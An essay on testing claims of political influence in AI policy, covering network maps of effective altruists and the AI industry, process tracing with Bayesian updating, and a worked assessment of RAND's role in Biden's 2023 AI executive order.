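The *Stanford Review* is a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987. On 29 October it published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. *Pacing the Frontier* credited two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organisational support. Wang links Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruism through forum accounts, past employers and political donations.

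Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. Anyone can open one, including the movement's critics, so the account is weak evidence. A talk Hedley gave at an effective altruism conference in 2016 is stronger evidence because it shows participation at a particular time. According to the article, Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025, also received money from the FTX Future Fund. That fund collapsed with the FTX exchange in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley's directorship. Both ties may be accurate, but they don't overlap in time, so a dated map would not present them as a route from FTX to Hedley.

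Wang's article relies on Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, it calls a "fellow effective altruist". But Crawford is a leading voice of progress studies, which Collier and Crawford treat as a separate movement from effective altruism in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* The institute's page *Steven Adler* lists him as a fellow, which is not obviously the same as an employee. It also mentions his four years at OpenAI. That is a much longer connection, and one to industry, but Wang's paragraph on Adler leaves it out.

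The donation tie has the most serious errors. Adler gave to the Jobs and Democracy PAC in April. Wang says this coincided with Anthropic's giving, arguing that the PAC gets most of its money from Public First and that Anthropic is Public First's primary funder. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million from Anthropic. Even with Anthropic's second donation in July, its share would be below 40%. A spokesperson also confirmed in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that the company had barred the use of its money in elections. A restricted gift can free up other money for campaigns, so Anthropic may still have helped the PACs indirectly. The company did not donate to the network's PACs, but Amodei and Leike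 personally did, and an accurate map would show their gifts instead.

Wang also describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as a request only for the tools to do so. Peter Wildeford, a policy advocate who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause, only the option of slowing down later. In a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it hoped to help develop such tools.

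The broader claim that Guidelight draws on AI safety circles has better support, and staff profiles show this more directly than Wang's chains do. MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a Guidelight researcher's earlier work with GovAI and Forethought, two research groups in the field. But people who write about AI safety for a living would be expected to share such backgrounds. "Premeditated" is a claim about plans, so evidence for it would have to be something like a draft or message from before the July incident.

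The article's rules would also implicate its publisher, the *Review*. The newspaper's co-founder was a lead donor to one of the oldest AI safety organisations, so two steps connect the newspaper to the movement it is investigating, but few readers would conclude from this that the newspaper is part of a plot.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026) describes a different network, arguing that people who once fought disinformation are now moving into AI safety. It mainly counts fellowships, journal articles, advisory seats and collaborations between organisations as ties. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry", and its founder, Mike Benz, was a State Department official in Trump's first administration.

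The report's main example is Aviv Ovadya, a former fellow of the German Marshall Fund who advised an OpenAI grant programme in 2023 and wrote for the *Journal of Democracy*. Because of that article, the report links him to the National Endowment for Democracy, the journal's parent body. By that rule, everyone who has published in the journal is tied to the endowment and to every other contributor. The report also says that Ovadya "lobbied for censorship" of Donald Trump on Facebook, but Facebook had already suspended Trump's account when Ovadya wrote to its Oversight Board in 2021. By the report's own description, Ovadya proposed alternatives to both a ban and a simple return, such as a seven-day delay on posts. These would have restricted Trump less than the suspension did, but more than full reinstatement.

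Another chain links METR, a group that tests AI models, to the federal government through RAND. METR has collaborated with RAND, and according to the report, RAND gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Even if every link is correct, any group that has ever worked with RAND would have the same connection. The money also comes from the government, so the chain could equally suggest that officials influence researchers.

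The report's claim that philanthropists subsidise reporting on AI risk is better supported. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names Open Philanthropy and three other donors to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose fellowships pay reporters at outlets including Bloomberg and the *Guardian*. This shows who pays the reporters, but not whether the donors affected any story.

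### Adding the industry's ties

Neither map is mainly about AI companies' own efforts to shape policy. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, focuses on those efforts in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The study counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It includes Anthropic among the donors and calls the giving an open effort to elect helpful candidates. If the total includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, over a fifth of the money came with a ban on using it for that purpose. The study also says that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, but neither a donation total nor a list of grants can establish this.

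The network looks considerably different depending on whether Anthropic is classed as "industry" or "AI safety". Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. The table combines that figure with Public First Action's figures for June, and all the amounts are minimums.

| Boundary rule | "Industry" money | "Safety" money |
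|---|---|---|
| Sort groups by the policy they campaign for | $140 million | $80 million |
| The same, but count Anthropic's gift as industry money | $160 million | $60 million |
| Count both networks as the AI industry | $220 million | None |

Sources differ on which networks to include. Demand Progress' *AI Money Watch Tracks Big Tech Super PAC* announces a website that tracks only Leading the Future. The American Prospect (2026) explained that Demand Progress had limited resources and that Anthropic seemed the less harmful company. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, treats both networks as AI industry money and finds that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million was spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, a figure that combines spending for and against him. A map should record whether each tie is friendly or hostile, because otherwise two opposing groups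 will appear to be campaigning together.

The same thing happens to the invented network if a company meets both the Senate aide and the agency fellow. In the last column, the funder's founder also holds shares in the company.

| Node | Betweenness without the company | With the company | With the company and the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Company | – | 2 | 3.33 |
| Think tank | 3 | 2 | 0.83 |
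| Fellowship programme | 3 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Senate aide | 0 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Agency fellow | 0 | 2 | 0.83 |

The funder is clearly the most central node at first. Adding the company to the map makes all six nodes equally central, and adding the shareholding then makes the funder and the company tie for most central. The grants, briefings and fellowships are the same throughout.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, almost the opposite of the charge that it is trying to hold them back. An investigator can give such people more than one label and publish the results for each way of drawing the boundary, so that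 readers can see which findings depend on where it is drawn.

A map with accurate, dated ties can show that two parties had an opportunity for contact. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI act as people intend, and joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment to its board described work on testing advanced models at the institute and its successor. So from 2024, someone who knew the nonprofit's ideas could have brought them into the government's tests. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit, and could have brought that company's ideas too. To find out whether either set of ideas changed a test, an investigator would need the institute's drafts from before and after Christiano arrived.

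## Testing each link in a chain of influence

Such drafts might show that the institute's tests had changed, but an investigator would need separate evidence to show that Christiano changed them, and further evidence to show whose ideas lay behind the change. Process tracing, the step-by-step reconstruction of a case, helps to organise this evidence. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing* (2015), attribute the term to psychologists, who used it for studies of the intermediate steps in people's thinking. The political scientist Alexander George borrowed it in 1979 for the study of historical decisions.

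### Writing out the chain and its rivals

In an invented case, a think tank sends a memo to a Senate aide in March. It proposes that AI companies should have to tell the government if anyone steals a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. In September the aide's senator introduces a bill with such a duty, and the think tank tells its donors that the memo put it there. The claimed chain has four links:

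1. The aide read the memo.
2. The memo persuaded the aide that the duty was a good idea.
3. The aide therefore added the duty to the draft.
4. The senator kept it in the bill.

The investigator then writes out the rival explanations, and notes what each explanation should have left behind before looking at any files.

| Explanation | Expected evidence |
|---|---|
| The memo persuaded the aide | Receipt of the memo before the duty entered the draft; the memo's reasoning in the aide's notes |
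| The aide adapted an existing law on cyberattacks | Definitions and deadlines from that law |
| A company asked for the duty | An earlier letter or meeting; exemptions that suit the company |
| A theft in the news alarmed everyone at once | No draft from before the theft; similar proposals elsewhere within weeks |
| The senator had already decided | A speech, note or draft from before March |

Bennett and Checkel advise looking for rival explanations in the accounts of scholars, specialists, journalists and the participants themselves. They warn against testing a favourite explanation first and turning to the others only when something doesn't fit. Checkel admits to a related mistake in an earlier study of how officials in European institutions changed their minds. He concentrated on who persuaded whom and overlooked the possibility that wider public debate had already made the arguments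 acceptable. A memo on AI theft might similarly succeed only because people in Washington were already talking about the subject.

An investigator who starts the timeline with the memo in March will miss that the senator had already decided in January. There is no general rule for when to stop, but more evidence of the same kind, such as a tenth e-mail confirming that the aide received the memo, eventually stops changing anyone's mind and is not worth much effort.

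### Four kinds of test

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified evidence by how certain a true claim is to produce it and how unlikely it is to appear otherwise. This gives four tests:

- A straw-in-the-wind test looks for evidence that is only somewhat more likely if the claim is true, so neither result settles much.
- A hoop test looks for evidence that a true claim should almost certainly produce. Failing it counts heavily against the claim, but passing it helps only a little, because false claims often pass too. Van Evera's example is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the crime.
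- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would rarely exist if the claim were false. Passing it counts heavily for the claim, but failing it does little damage, since murderers hide their guns.
- A doubly decisive test does both jobs. A bank camera that films the robbers' faces incriminates the guilty and clears everyone else.

| Test | Example from the invented case | If the claim passes | If it fails |
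|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The aide went to the think tank's events that spring | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | The aide received the memo before the duty entered the draft | Slight support | Claim nearly ruled out |
| Smoking gun | The bill repeats a mistaken legal citation from the memo | Strong support | Slight doubt |
| Doubly decisive | A full drafting record, with reasons for every clause, credits the memo | Claim nearly proved | Claim nearly ruled out |

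The labels are approximate. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, pointed out that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. One example is the claim that women have a relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If this is true, women there should be fairly literate and long-lived. They are, and because this is unusual in a poor region, passing the test gives the claim real support. Receiving a memo is a much easier test to pass, since the think tank may have sent it to every Senate office.

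Failing a smoking-gun test can also matter more than usual. If the senator's office nearly always thanks outside experts by name when it introduces a bill, an announcement that omits the think tank is a reason to doubt that the think tank influenced the bill.

The strength of a smoking gun also depends on context. Bennett and Checkel observe that a gun in someone's hand is weaker evidence at a shooting range. Similarly, a shared phrase is weaker evidence if a dozen advocacy groups use the same model clause. The mistaken citation would show that someone copied from the memo, but a senator who had already decided on the duty might have told the aide to copy it to save time. The citation is therefore a smoking gun for influence on the wording, but becomes one for influence on the decision only after the investigator has looked for signs of an earlier decision and found none.

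### Updating with numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change an investigator's confidence. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) P(*E* | *H*) / [P(*H*) P(*E* | *H*) + P(not *H*) P(*E* | not *H*)]

Here P(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the new evidence, and P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true.

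Suppose the investigator assigns a prior probability of 0.30 to the claim that the memo put the duty in the bill. The probability that the aide received the memo in time is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.60 if it is false. Given that the aide received the memo, the probability that the mistaken citation appears in the bill is 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.03 if it is false.

| Result | Calculation | Probability of the claim |
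|---|---|---|
| Hoop test passed | (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) | 0.40 |
| Smoking-gun test then passed | (0.404 × 0.30) / (0.404 × 0.30 + 0.596 × 0.03) | 0.87 |
| Hoop test failed instead | (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.40) | 0.05 |

The citation raises the estimate much more than receipt of the memo does, even though a citation would appear less than a third of the time if the claim were true. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. This ratio is about 1.6 for receipt of the memo and 10 for the citation. Without the citation, the probability would have fallen only from 0.40 to 0.33.

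Bennett and Checkel illustrate the same arithmetic with Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo*, which argued that moral revulsion helped to stop American leaders from using nuclear weapons after 1945. If that is right, someone should have raised moral objections when leaders discussed using the weapons, which is a hoop test. A smoking gun would be advocates of nuclear use complaining that such objections constrained them. Tannenwald found both. With a prior of 0.40 and other illustrative numbers, the objections raise the probability that her argument is right only to 0.46, while the complaints on their own raise it to 0.73. Leaders who had other reasons for holding back might still have talked about morality, but advocates had little reason to complain about a constraint that did not exist. For similar reasons, an industry lobbyist's complaint that a think tank wrote a clause is usually better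 evidence than the think tank's own annual report.

Evidence can fit a claim and still make it less likely. Suppose a think tank asked the senator for ten things and a trade association asked for two. The investigator knows that one of them got a single request into the bill, and at first thinks each equally likely to have done so. The bill contains something both had requested. Assuming every item on a list had the same chance of success, the probability that this item would be the one in the bill is 1/10 if the think tank succeeded and 1/2 if the association did. The think tank's chance of being responsible therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/6. An organisation with a long list of recommendations can often point to a match, so each match is weak evidence of its influence.

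A high probability also doesn't mean a large effect. According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide for programme evaluators, the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. A result of 0.87 is the probability that the memo put one duty into one bill, which could be a minor one.

### Two common errors

Investigators often count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a newspaper reports that the memo changed the senator's bill. If such a story has a 0.6 probability of appearing when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, it raises the claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.56. Two more outlets then run the story. An investigator who treats all three reports as independent will arrive at 0.92, but if all three rest on one leak from the think tank, the probability should stay at 0.56. Given the first story, the other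 two were equally likely to appear whether or not the claim was true, so their likelihood ratio is 1. They would add evidence only if their reporters had found their own sources.

The same applies to a fact that has already affected the prior. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, show that entering a fact twice, once as background and once as evidence, doesn't change the result if the calculation is done properly, because "X and X" is logically equivalent to "X". The danger is in treating the second X as new.

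The other error is to judge a chain by its typical link. If each of the four links in the invented case is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Every step looks probable, yet the whole account is more likely wrong than right. For the chain to be 80% likely, each link would have to be about 95% likely. Extra detail makes an account of influence more vivid, but each added step that might not have happened makes it less probable. The 41% applies only to this route, however. The think tank might also have influenced the bill through a conversation with the senator, which would have to be assessed as a separate chain.

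### Why ideas are hard to trace

The weakest link in such chains is usually the one where an idea changes someone's mind. To establish that link, Jacobs, in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, requires an investigator to show that officials believed the idea, that they didn't believe it merely because of their practical incentives, and that they applied it to the decision in question.

Beliefs are hard to measure because politicians and officials have reasons to misreport them. People who want a larger budget or a better job tend to talk about the public good, both at the time and in later interviews and memoirs. This biases the record towards high-minded explanations. An official who supports AI safety testing because it would enlarge their agency will probably cite catastrophic risk as the reason.

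A politician's beliefs and interests also tend to favour the same policy, because voters and ministers choose people who share their goals. In an earlier working paper, *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, Jacobs (2011) gives the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, who made Soviet foreign policy more accommodating in the 1980s. Gorbachev may have sincerely believed in new ideas about security. But economic weakness and a Western arms build-up gave any Soviet leader a reason to seek better relations, and they probably also helped people with such ideas to rise. Researchers have many such rival motives to rule out, since a politician may be pursuing the general welfare, the good of one group, re-election or money.

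Finally, much of the process happens in people's heads. Bargaining between two offices usually involves meetings and letters, but an aide who reads a memo and changes their mind may leave no trace.

### Where to look for an idea's effects

Private communications can be better evidence of officials' reasoning because officials have less need to impress the public. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used minutes and letters to show that American officials planning the Vietnam War repeatedly reasoned from the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and from the Korean War. Omissions can be informative too. Jacobs studied the records of Germany's 1889 pension scheme, whose designers thought of it as a form of insurance. They never discussed the risk that a later government would raid the pension fund, although some of them would have benefited from pointing it out, and the fund was gone within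 30 years. Their silence suggests that the insurance analogy had limited what they noticed. This inference requires fairly complete transcripts. Even in private, officials may also choose arguments to win over colleagues.

In an AI case, agency e-mails that repeat reasoning unique to the think tank, including its blind spots, would be much better evidence of influence than e-mails that only use the words "catastrophic risk".

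When people's interests change, what they do next can show whether they were acting on beliefs or interests. After the Second World War, American presidents and Congress kept lowering trade barriers even as the country's trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection. The political scientist Judith Goldstein took this as a sign that they believed in free trade. Similarly, a federal official who kept arguing for AI safety rules after January 2025, when doing so had become bad for a career, would more likely have believed in them than one who stopped.

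The order of events within a single decision can also help test a link. In the 1920s British ministers proposed to build up a fund for future pensions. A committee of civil servants rejected the plan because they did not trust politicians to leave the money alone, and there is no sign that anyone considered it again before the government adopted a scheme without a fund in 1925. This sequence counts against electoral motives as the explanation, even though the scheme was popular with voters, because the ministers, who had elections to win, had proposed the less popular option and unelected officials had stopped it. Such sequences can mislead if people who act early are anticipating what others will accept later.

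Another approach is to follow the idea through an organisation. The idea should have existed before the decision, and the decision-makers should have had a way to encounter it. If only some colleagues with the same interests have encountered the idea, an investigator can compare their positions. Andrew Bennett's study of Soviet and Russian military interventions found that veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the fiercest opponents of war in Chechnya within the armed forces, although the military as a whole stood to gain resources from it. The veterans' experience explains this split better than the military's interests do. An investigator could likewise compare officials who attended a think tank's briefings with others in the same office who did not, after checking that the attendees hadn't gone because they already agreed.

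Another way to trace influence is to follow the people who carry ideas between institutions. Margaret Weir compared how the economic theories of John Maynard Keynes entered the American and British governments. American agencies hired many outsiders, so Keynesians got in during the 1930s, but they never gained a secure position and policy remained unsteady. The British Treasury kept them out until the Second World War, but they then stayed in permanent posts and their ideas dominated policy for about 30 years. In both countries, policy followed the Keynesians' standing in government, which is better evidence of influence than a list of appointments. That evidence would still be misleading if politicians had picked the experts to justify what they already wanted to do.

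Checking the content of a decision can overturn an otherwise plausible account of influence. Alastair Iain Johnston studied why China became more cooperative on arms control in the 1980s and 1990s. Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes and joined American training programmes, much of it before the change, so the claim that they had absorbed new ideas there passed a hoop test. But China mostly joined agreements that placed little burden on its military and avoided those with substantial binding limits. Johnston concluded that the new ideas had not caused the shift. An influence map would have shown the visits and the training, and its readers could easily have concluded the opposite.

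A poor match between a proposal and the final decision does not always rule out influence, because most decisions are compromises. If a bill contains a weaker duty than the think tank wanted, the investigator should check whether someone with the power to block the bill demanded that the missing parts be left out.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that the probabilities are invented. Nobody has a large sample of similar memos and bills from which to calculate 0.30 or 0.03, and two decimal places may suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Bennett and Checkel reply that any investigator who draws a conclusion from evidence already makes such assumptions, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. Investigators can also use ranges instead of single figures.

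Strong evidence can also bring people's estimates closer together. In one of the book's examples, two people start with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 that a coin has heads on both sides. After ten heads in a row, their probabilities are 0.91 and 0.999. But political evidence is seldom as clear as a coin toss, and people may disagree about what the evidence means as well as about the prior. The table repeats the invented case under different assumptions, with both tests passed.

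| Prior | Citation appears in 3% of cases where the claim is false | Citation appears in 10% of such cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

A believer and a sceptic could read the same documents and reach 0.87 and 0.35. But the table identifies something they could investigate together, which is how often the mistaken citation appears in documents unrelated to the memo. Fairfield and Charman (2017) defend the method on similar grounds in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*. They concede that its probabilities "cannot be unambiguously specified", but think it helps locate the source of a disagreement and train researchers' intuition. They also used it to reanalyse Fairfield's earlier research on taxing economic elites, an exercise they describe as the first of its kind. For most studies of AI policy, a few sentences on how likely the key evidence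 would be under each explanation will be more honest than a precise final number.

Another objection is that investigators can choose their tests after seeing the evidence. Someone who has found the mistaken citation can declare it a smoking gun and ignore the other traces the memo should have left but didn't. Writing down predictions in advance would prevent this, but researchers often discover the best explanation only by reading the files. Bennett and Checkel accept explanations found this way, provided the researcher then tests them against different evidence, which may come from the same case. If the citation suggested the claim, the aide's calendar or an interview with the drafter could test it.

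Missing archives are harder to deal with. The failed hoop test in the invented case reduced the claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.05, but that assumed complete records. If only 40% of the relevant e-mails survive and reach the investigator, whether or not the claim is true, the chance of finding proof that the aide received the memo is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 if the claim is true and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 if it is false. Finding nothing then lowers the claim's probability only from 0.30 to 0.26.

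How much a lack of evidence matters depends on whether the event would have left a record, whether anyone had a reason to hide or destroy that record, and how hard the investigator looked. Bennett and Checkel give the example of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. In early 2003 the lack of evidence was not conclusive, since Saddam Hussein had good reasons to hide such weapons. It became conclusive after the US Army had occupied the country and searched it for months. An empty reply to one request for an agency's e-mails is closer to the situation in early 2003 than to the one after the search.

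Closed records also limit how confident anyone should be in a claim of influence, but an investigator can predict what they will contain. When studying European institutions, Checkel used interviews and other documents to predict how officials had influenced one another in small groups. Meeting minutes, once declassified, confirmed the predictions. Someone studying an AI rule could publish similar predictions while a freedom-of-information request is pending.

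## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023. In December, Politico reported that RAND, the research institution Jason Matheny heads, had helped to write it. Few claims about AI risk thinkers can be checked against as much public evidence. The order is long, so RAND could have shaped some clauses but not others.

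### What section 4 required

Most of the dispute concerns section 4, on safety and security. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons or by evading human control. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require companies that were developing such models, or intended to, to report

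- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected these from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers search a model for dangerous abilities and flaws.

The order required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. The order set interim limits to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own.

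| Subject of the report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

A cluster at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

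Section 4 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write testing guidelines. The reporting duties did not require developers to obtain a licence or let the government stop a release.

### The public chronology

The table gives the main public dates but not the date RAND delivered a draft, which would be the most useful one to an investigator.

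| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2021 | Executive Order 13984, from the last full day of Trump's first term, addresses foreign hackers' use of American cloud services |
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" |
| 8 March 2023 | Matheny suggests to a Senate committee that the government track AI hardware |
| 19 April 2023 | Matheny proposes mandatory reports on clusters, training runs and models |
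| May 2023 | The heads of four AI companies meet officials at the White House |
| July 2023 | Companies make voluntary safety commitments |
| 19 September 2023 | Jeff Alstott of RAND proposes security rules for models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Late October 2023 | Matheny tells an internal RAND meeting that RAND helped with the order |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |

RAND's proposals came before the order, so they could have shaped it. But the companies' commitments and the government's own earlier work also came before the order, so timing alone doesn't show that RAND influenced it.

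### The evidence that RAND helped

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gathered most of the evidence in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024. Much of that evidence reached the public through one news report, although it looks like the testimony of several witnesses.

| Evidence | What it supports | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny's remarks to the internal meeting | RAND helped the White House to draft the order | Matheny, through Politico |
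| A RAND spokesperson's statement | RAND gave initial recommendations for some provisions | RAND, through Politico |
| Politico's account of the drafting | RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 | Politico's reporting |
| Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023 | RAND received $16 million for work on AI risks | The funder's grant records |
| Cruz's letter | RAND had an "outsized role", and the order contains all six of its recommendations | Politico for the drafting; Cruz's comparison of two texts for the six recommendations |

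Matheny, as RAND's head addressing its staff, had reason to make their work sound important, while RAND's spokesperson, answering questions about donors, had reason to play it down. Both still accepted that RAND had contributed, so that is close to certain. The size of the contribution is less certain because Politico is the only source for the "substantial" drafts. Cruz's letter repeats Politico's report, so it cannot corroborate it.

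Politico identified one contributor as RAND's senior information scientist, which was Alstott's title. Alstott had previously worked on technology for the White House science office and the National Security Council, and so would have known how such orders are written.

The grant records are independent of Politico's reporting, but they show who paid for RAND's work, not who drafted the order. Cruz gave the year of the grants but not the months, which matters because money awarded in October could not have paid for text that RAND finished in the summer. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies; its money came mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

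The letter asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had advised the government on the order. Comparing dated copies of RAND's drafts and the White House's drafts would come close to a doubly decisive test.

### Tracing the reporting duty and the threshold

RAND's public proposal in March 2023 did not yet specify a threshold or legal power. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance hardware goes and what people use it for.

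Six weeks later, Matheny (2023) made the idea much more specific in *Artificial Intelligence*, urging the use of the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Among RAND's testimonies, this is the closest published forerunner of the order's reporting duty, because it proposed using the same law for the same subjects six months before the order.

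The act is a surprising choice for AI safety, so the match between the April testimony and the order is fairly strong evidence of RAND's influence. It is not conclusive, though. The Commerce Department was already using the act to survey important industries, according to a later proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). A government lawyer who wanted mandatory reports without waiting for Congress could have found the same power without RAND's help.

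The threshold has a similar history. Matheny's example in April was 10²⁷ *bit* operations. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, not far below the order's limit of 10²⁶. In September, Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) gave the same figure as the order.

Two things weaken that match as evidence. Alstott described 10²⁶ operations as several times more than any earlier AI system had used, so anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models would probably have chosen it. An investigator should check other groups' papers and companies' proposals from that summer for the same figure. Alstott also testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when RAND may already have been advising on the text, so he could have taken the number from a White House draft.

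The cluster limit fits RAND's proposals less well. Alstott suggested a threshold of 10,000 advanced chips. A leading chip of 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10,000 of them could perform about 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's limit. Matheny's example of 1,000 chips would have been about a hundredth of the limit. Neither testimony contains the 10²³ threshold for biological models. RAND may have proposed the order's figures in private, but its public statements do not show that it did.

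### Did the order contain "all six" recommendations?

Cruz's claim that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations is easier to check, because both texts are public.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make operators report large clusters, secure them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters; sought identity checks and reports only for foreign cloud customers |
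| Require developers to protect models above 10²⁶ operations from theft | Made developers describe their protections, but set no standard for them |
| Have independent assessors review these models, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Made companies report the results of their own tests |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Included no such arrangement in the reporting provisions |
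| Require gene-synthesis providers to check who their customers are | Made screening a condition of federal research funding (section 4.4) |
| Require screening of synthetic genes for dangerous sequences | Used the same funding condition |

The subjects overlap heavily, but the order adopted none of the six in full. The largest difference concerns the power to hold back a model, the strongest measure on Alstott's list. RAND's three testimonies that year contain 18 numbered suggestions, so some matches were likely whoever wrote the order. One suggestion mentions watermarks for AI-generated text, which the order also covered.

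### Reed, the companies and earlier policy

A magazine profile from the week of the signing, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, credits Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, with leading the work. Reed had put AI on a handwritten list of technology policies in early 2021, and the White House science office then wrote the 2022 blueprint under his guidance. By late 2023 he was chairing AI meetings scheduled three times a week, which the national security adviser and the president's chief economic adviser regularly attended.

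This makes it very unlikely that the order owed its existence to RAND. But Reed worried most about faked voices, scams and discrimination, which helps explain the provisions on watermarks and housing but does little to explain a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reed also said in the profile that policymakers did not have to understand how "these microscopic things work". Presumably someone else settled the technical details, possibly RAND or the government's own specialists. The profile never mentions RAND, but that is only weak evidence that RAND wasn't involved, because a profile of one official would seldom list outside drafters.

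Reed had outside advisers too. In the spring, amid the alarm that followed ChatGPT, he met Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up in 2018. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that AI would shake the foundations of American life. Tracing influence on the order through Reed's ties instead of Matheny's would lead to the Center for Humane Technology rather than RAND.

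The companies' commitments are a better explanation for the tests. After the May meeting, Reed's office worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might accept. The version published in July listed biological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and self-replication among the subjects for testing. Section 4.2 lists the same four in the same order, and none of RAND's three testimonies mentions self-replication. This is nearly conclusive evidence that the commitments were a source. It does not show who first suggested the list, since officials and companies wrote it together.

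The part of section 4 on foreign cloud customers cites Executive Order 13984 and uses its definitions, so it extended a policy from Trump's first term. Matheny had proposed customer checks in April 2023, but only in Defense Department contracts.

### A verdict for each provision

| Provision | Best public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to issue an order | Reed's work since 2021 and the July commitments | Very unlikely to have depended on RAND |
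| Mandatory reports on models and clusters | Matheny's April testimony, RAND's admissions and Politico's report | RAND probably shaped the content; whether the duty would have existed without RAND is unknown |
| The 10²⁶ threshold | The same number in Alstott's testimony | Plausible, but not established |
| The biological and cluster thresholds | No match in RAND's testimonies | No specific evidence for RAND |
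| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Order 13984 | Mainly an extension of earlier policy; RAND may have helped to apply it to AI training |
| Red-team tests | The list in the July commitments | Mainly from the commitments |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Alstott's testimony, and federal screening guidance dating from 2010 | RAND may have added support to an existing policy |

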